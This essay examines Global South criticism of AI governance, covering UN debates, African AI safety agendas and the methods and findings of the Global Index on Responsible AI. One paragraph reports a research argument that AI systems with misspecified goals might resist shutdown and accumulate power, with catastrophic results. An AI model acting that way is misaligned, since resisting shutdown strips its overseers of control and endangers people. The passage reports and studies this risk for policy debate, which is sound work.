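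In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, writes that the organisers framed the session on safety around interoperability, meaning how to make national rules compatible. She says the question of what counts as safe hardly came up as a result. Southern delegates raised it anyway. Pakistan's delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places hold the infrastructure, they also hold most of the evidence about its risks.

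Interoperability was already in the terms that the General Assembly adopted in August 2025, so that framing can't be attributed to Northern firms alone. The UN's new expert panel also presented a preliminary report at the Dialogue, which Orembo says found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South. One of the report's examples was machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

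Five civil society coalitions, including the two Southern ones, later reviewed the event in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the meeting a welcome beginning. But they said that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part, that campaigners had few chances to talk directly to governments, and that speakers needed clearer notice of their slots. They also asked for help with visas, especially for people from the South. This matters for the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, because an open invitation is of little use to people who can't enter the country.

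### Pacing and gatekeeping

By the time leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly in September 2026, governments in the United States and Europe were debating whether to slow frontier AI development. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five in 2022, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News.

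At a Security Council briefing on 23 September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that Pakistan took calls for a slowdown in AI development seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The worry is reasonable even for someone who supports a slowdown. A pause in frontier development could keep the present leaders ahead, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty let five states keep their weapons while the others renounced them. Whether it would do so depends on what the leaders share in return, and Dar's remark is best read as the start of that negotiation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies a slowdown would restrain, took part in the same session.

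Several Southern leaders made the critics' argument themselves. Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every state should have had the chance to shape the rules. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister objected to receiving norms that developing countries had not properly helped to write. The country's prime minister tied the issue to its cobalt mining, and South Africa's minister also linked having a say in the rules to Africa's minerals.

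Other Southern governments wanted different things. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. India defended each nation's right to build its own models and set its own strategy. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents, which most Northern governments would be unlikely to offer. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Southern governments would still disagree if they had more power over the agenda, and some of their proposals might suit technology companies very well.

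### Is catastrophic risk a Northern concern?

Shettima's line fits a common view that fear of runaway AI is a preoccupation of rich countries. Png classed this fear as a Northern concern. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), the organisers' write-up of a June 2025 webinar on safety at the University of Cape Town, sets aside "killer robots" and existential threats to focus on what safety means in Africa, and for whom.

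The speaker was Samuel Segun, lead author of the fullest African statement on the subject. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as concerned with significant threats to the security of humanity and the environment. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects, following the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for the AI summits, and gives African examples. AI-altered audio spread falsehoods during Kenya's 2022 election, someone used ChatGPT to try to sway Ghana's presidential vote, and activists in Uganda fear the facial recognition cameras police have installed.

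They found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Their plan has five parts:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
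- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

Segun and colleagues accept that frontier models pose universal risks, but they fear that influential states will address the technical aspects of safety and neglect the social and economic ones. They therefore keep the North's vocabulary, and even the institution it favours most, but change what these cover. The funding still comes largely from the North. The paper led to an African Hub on AI Safety at the University of Cape Town, which Canadian and British public funds support, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026).

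Some African researchers give much more weight to extreme risk. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) asked what Southern countries could do about global catastrophes from AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case a year later in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They expect AI systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Developers cannot yet specify those goals reliably, and human raters sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake. A system with the wrong goal might resist shutdown and gather resources and power to achieve it, which could cause mass death or even human extinction.

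Extinction would affect every country, but Abungu and Iradukunda's more distinctive argument is that advanced AI would do disproportionate harm in countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict or economies built on cheap labour. They add that deaths in the South would be especially unjust if the technology had been built in the North and mainly for its benefit. Because a national ban is easy to evade over the internet, they want Southern governments to form coalitions and press the leading companies and Western states while the systems are still in development.

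Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, turn this into a proposal for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths (or, for OpenAI, grave injuries) or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kenya's economy produces roughly $120 billion a year, so AI could ruin it without reaching the financial threshold. Ireri and colleagues replace that threshold with 5 per cent of a country's GDP, which for Kenya would be about $6 billion. They argue that tests designed for Western conditions may miss how a failure could spread through fragile infrastructure. They are more cautious about loss of control. They expect African conditions to expose faults that all such systems share, because the systems will meet situations unlike their training, rather than to produce a separate African kind of misalignment.

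These researchers and the decolonial critics both object that people elsewhere write the rules and design the tests, and both worry about concentrated power. Abungu and colleagues draw on decolonial studies to argue that advanced AI could deepen the subordination of Southern cultures. The two camps also share members. Chinasa Okolo, whose study with Raji supplied some of the membership counts, co-wrote the paper on severe risks, and Abungu co-wrote the African safety agenda.

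The critics disagree about which harms should come first. Ireri and colleagues count a risk as severe only if it is sudden enough to overwhelm a society's ordinary ways of coping. Orembo calls frontier concerns legitimate, but uses the word "existential" for slow harms, such as credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance or a welfare system that allows no appeal. Ireri and colleagues' definition would exclude these slow harms, however many people they hurt. A regional institute could study both kinds of harm, as Orembo and Segun each propose, but it would have to split a small budget between the two.

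The critics also disagree about whether the field of AI safety is worth joining. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Blackness in the AI safety literature and concludes that the field does not intend to save everyone. Such an absence is good evidence of the field's priorities but weaker evidence of its intentions. Abungu and Ireri want to influence the field from within, while the two Southern coalitions in Geneva wanted to change who owns the computing power.

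African governments have mostly kept out of this argument. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with national strategies. Every strategy heavily emphasised development. Where governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan plainly wish governments would worry more about catastrophic risk, a strong interest of the effective altruism movement, and they thank attendees of one of the movement's conferences. They suggest that governments don't worry more partly because technology companies encourage optimism about adoption. If so, corporate influence in Africa discourages talk of catastrophe.

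The "structural" risks that Iluobe and Selvan found largely missing included uncontrollable AI, but also the concentration of power and dependence on foreign technology, which are the decolonial critics' own subjects. Kenya's strategy was an exception, as it discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms. Until the speeches of September 2026, most of these governments had given the decolonial critics about as little attention as they gave the people worried about extinction.

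## The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) scores countries out of 100 on how well their laws, policies and institutions protect people's rights as AI spreads. Researchers in Cape Town produce the index, which has appeared twice, in 2024 and July 2026. It covers what governments do at home, which membership lists and accounts of summits leave out.

### Who makes the index

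Research ICT Africa, the institute where Liz Orembo works, was originally responsible for the index and is still often credited with it. The institute launched the project in December 2021 at a side event of President Joe Biden's Summit for Democracy, with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), according to Freight News' *New index measures responsible use of AI*. Rachel Adams, who later co-wrote the African safety agenda, was then a director at the institute.

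In May 2024 the Global Center on AI Governance, a new think tank led by Adams, opened in the same city. *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance*, its launch notice, said that the Center would house the index but did not explain why the project had moved. The Center has published both editions, and the first names Research ICT Africa only as one of several collaborating organisations. AI4D, a Canadian and British programme, funds the work. Its *Global Index on Responsible AI* lists the East-West Management Institute, an American non-profit, as a partner for the second edition, along with ten regional research hubs.

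In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) complained that players from Europe and North America dominated accounts of what governments should do about AI. They wanted to fill gaps left by other studies in the data on Africa, Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and the Caribbean. They have largely succeeded for Africa. In the 2026 edition, 39 of the 135 countries it covers are African, which is close to Africa's share of UN membership. The only countries it covers in Oceania are Australia and New Zealand, so no Pacific island state has a score.

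### From evidence to score

The Center hired one local researcher in each of the 135 countries. They looked for evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, so the index misses anything governments adopted since. Local researchers can read documents that a foreign team would miss, which avoids the language bias of the 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues. But they still depend on what a government makes public, so a ministry that runs a good programme and publishes nothing about it will probably look inactive.

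The evidence falls under three "pillars", which GIRAI's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a set of slides, lays out in a matrix:

- AI policy covers 17 topics, from gender equality to public procurement. For each topic, the researcher looks for frameworks (laws, strategies or guidelines) and for initiatives, meaning things the government has actually done.
- Civil society engagement covers the work of campaign groups and other organisations, and whether the government has a way of involving them in AI policy.
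- Enabling conditions are background measures such as the rule of law, labour rights, cybersecurity and access to the internet.

The index also groups what it measures into five dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and AI use in public services. A country loses points if the researcher finds that its government uses AI in a way the index classes as an unacceptable risk.

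Nigeria, Africa's top scorer with 45.93, is an example. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026) describes some of the evidence. On AI literacy, Nigeria's framework is its 2025 national AI strategy, which commits the government to teaching people about AI. Nigeria also has an initiative, 3 Million Technical Talent, which trains young people in AI and machine learning.

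Nigeria's framework on children's rights is a binding law, the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023, which requires a parent or guardian to consent before anyone processes a child's data. A 2025 directive adds further safeguards. The Act also prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing, which would fit under the topic of human oversight.

The Center repeats this exercise for the remaining topics to get the policy pillar score, then combines it with the other two pillars and subtracts any penalty. Nigeria scored 45.93, which ranked it 38th in the world. The slides and the press release do not give the weights, so readers cannot recalculate the score from these sources or tell how much of it reflects Nigeria's AI policy and how much reflects its courts and internet connections.

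The weight on background conditions matters because Adams originally planned to treat poor countries differently. In *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams (2022) proposed sorting countries into three levels of resources and judging each on a scale for its own level. The proposal drew on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty that more than 140 countries had ratified. Under the treaty, a government must do everything it can with the resources it has, but does not have to deliver at once what a rich state can.

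The 2026 slides and press release describe no such levels. The third pillar seems to have the opposite effect, since two governments with identical AI policies would get different scores if one had weaker courts. There is a good argument for this, because a right to compensation does little for people where courts don't function. But it makes the score a better measure of how well a country protects people than of its government's effort.

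### What the 2026 edition found

The average country scored about 35. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the press release for the second edition, reports a wide gap between North and South:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 2026 | 55 | 27 |
| Topics covered by frameworks, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
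| Topics covered by frameworks, second edition | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of framework cases that are non-binding | 42% | 78% |

The number of topics that the average Southern country covers rose by 88 per cent between the editions, compared with 35 per cent in the North. Even so, that country still covers fewer than half of the topics. The North started higher and added more topics, so the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

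The difference in binding law is larger still. If the percentages in the table apply evenly, the average Southern country has binding rules on about one topic and the average Northern country on more than six. Much of this gap is probably due to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Eight of the top ten countries are EU members, including Slovenia, Latvia and Estonia, none of which is a major AI power. EU institutions wrote one law for all member states, and no Southern region has an equivalent.

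Researchers found evidence of implementation for 55 per cent of active frameworks worldwide and 45 per cent of those in the South. The worldwide figure includes the South, so the gap between South and North must be more than ten points.

Africa had the lowest average of any region, at 22. Only Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco scored above the world average. African frameworks covered a topic in 170 cases and were legally enforceable in 21 per cent of them, or fewer than one case per country. African governments had implemented about 66 per cent of their frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability. This gap fits the emphasis on development that Iluobe and Selvan found.

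Some Southern countries ranked high, though, with Brazil 11th in the world and Chile 14th. Uruguay (56.99) scored higher than the United States (53.34), and Nigeria scored higher than China (43.58). The two leading AI powers therefore have mediocre scores, which makes it hard to argue that scores simply reflect power.

### Why the two editions don't match

*AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), from the Global Center on AI Governance, reports that the Netherlands led the 2024 edition, followed by Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was not in the top 15 in 2026. The Center rebuilt the index between the two editions, so the scores are not evidence of a collapse in American AI policy.

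The first edition covered 138 countries and 19 topics, grouped into three dimensions. Its third pillar was the work of "non-state actors", including companies and universities. In its place, the second edition has a civil society pillar and a separate pillar for background conditions. Adams and colleagues also adjusted the first edition's scores with figures from the World Bank and from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. Because of these differences in method, a country could have moved up or down in 2026 without changing its laws.

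Counts of countries with a framework on a particular topic are safer to compare. In 2024, 35 countries had a framework that provided for redress when AI causes harm. By 2026, about 58 countries (43 per cent) had one. So the growth in Southern policy looks real, although the Center does not explain in its press release how it matched topics across the two editions, and its definitions may have changed.

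### Testing the critics' claims against the index

None of the 17 topics concerns seats in a forum, the drafting of texts or the choice of agenda. The first edition came closer with a topic on international cooperation, which scored highest of all, mostly because countries could cite their adoption of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Nearly every country could do well on this measure by endorsing a non-binding text, so it would have been of little use to the critics. The second edition has no such topic.

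The five highest scorers in Latin America (Brazil, Chile, Uruguay, Colombia and Costa Rica) all follow the OECD AI Principles. Of the six African countries above the world average, three (Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya) are among the six African states that had joined at least one of the seven initiatives in the UN's 2024 count.

That overlap is far larger than chance would produce, but it doesn't show that a seat leads to better policy at home. Governments with more staff and money are more likely both to be invited and to write AI strategies. The index also draws on the OECD principles for its indicators, so a country that follows them has an advantage.

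The index is more useful for examining who speaks for a country once it has a seat. Only 36 of the 135 countries (27 per cent) have working mechanisms for civil society to take part in AI governance. Png's example of the Kenyan groups that sued their own government is therefore not an isolated problem. Most governments that send a delegation to Geneva or New Delhi, from the North or the South, lack such mechanisms at home.

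The Index also measures the neglect of labour and the environment that Png criticises. Only 27 per cent of countries have a framework on AI's environmental effects, and 83 per cent of those frameworks are non-binding. Frameworks in 29 per cent of countries include labour protections, compared with 53 per cent for retraining workers. Most of the 135 countries are Southern, so Southern governments must also be neglecting these issues, which makes it harder to blame the neglect solely on the North's control of forum agendas.

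The index covers almost nothing about the power of Northern firms. Adams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it does not measure the actions or impacts of big technology companies. GIRAI's slides for 2026 list the concentration of infrastructure, data and markets in a few hands as one of AI's systemic risks, yet no policy topic covers it. The first edition had a topic on competition authorities, which police monopolies, but the index no longer includes it. Mining and data labelling have no topic of their own either. These omissions make the index less useful to the critics, because a government could score well even if its public services ran entirely on rented American software.

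### Whose standards?

A decolonial critic could fairly ask why an African institution should grade African governments on rules that others wrote. The Center based its indicators on existing commitments, including the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD principles, whose spread had worried Mohamed and colleagues. European countries took the top ten places. On this reading, the index presents Northern preferences as a neutral score and implies that the South should catch up.

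Adams anticipated part of this objection in the 2022 founding paper, accepting that human rights have a distinctly Western history and that anyone who grants rights to "humanity" has already assumed who counts as human. In response, Adams promised to consult women's groups, Indigenous scholars and people from the South, and noted that Southern researchers were leading the project. Adams also reported that Paula Ricaurte, a professor in Mexico, had asked for the index to cover harm done in making AI, including to data labellers and the environment, and said these issues would be "a central concern". The 2026 matrix only partly fulfils that promise, through its general topics on labour and the environment.

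The other reading is that the index measures governments against what they have already agreed to. The Center makes this case in *Why is global measurement important?*, where it calls UNESCO's text the leading framework and notes that 193 countries adopted it in 2021. Adams planned from the start to build the index mainly on that text, which followed two years of worldwide consultation. African, Asian and Latin American governments voted for it. Dismissing it as Northern would deny that they meant what they voted for, which is close to the mistake Táíwò accuses decolonial writers of making.

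The second reading is the better one for UNESCO's text, but it does not work for the OECD's. Most of the 135 countries never adopted the OECD principles, so a low score on an indicator that comes only from them would not show a broken promise. The United States, by contrast, adopted the OECD principles but was outside UNESCO in 2021 and is about to leave again. An index that dropped those principles would have less basis for holding to account the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

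The index gives credit for laws, oversight bodies and impact assessments, which is how the EU governs AI. A government that prefers light regulation on principle, as Argentina's does, will tend to score badly, and so will one that lacks the staff to regulate. The score does not distinguish between them, a problem that neither text settles. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that any index is open to "cultural and political biases". In a foreword to their report, the founder of the Paris Peace Forum, which gave the project an award in 2022, called the method solid but compared all indices to a sausage factory.

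Most of the index's funding comes from the Global North. Canada's IDRC and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund the second edition, with smaller sums from the Canadian government and a Latin American development bank. The first edition also had a grant from USAID, the American aid agency. The index grades its donors' own governments, but it has not rated Canada, the longest-standing donor, highly. Canada scored 55.17 in 2026, below Brazil, Chile and Uruguay.

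The Center also works with the companies that the critics worry about. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists a project with Google to train African data protection authorities and write a paper on cloud policy, and one with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. Google also backed a course on the economics of AI. The press release doesn't name either company as a funder of the index, and the decision not to measure companies dates from the first edition, before the year the annual report covers. Still, it would be awkward for a think tank that advises African regulators on cloud policy with Google's help to add the missing topic on monopolies.
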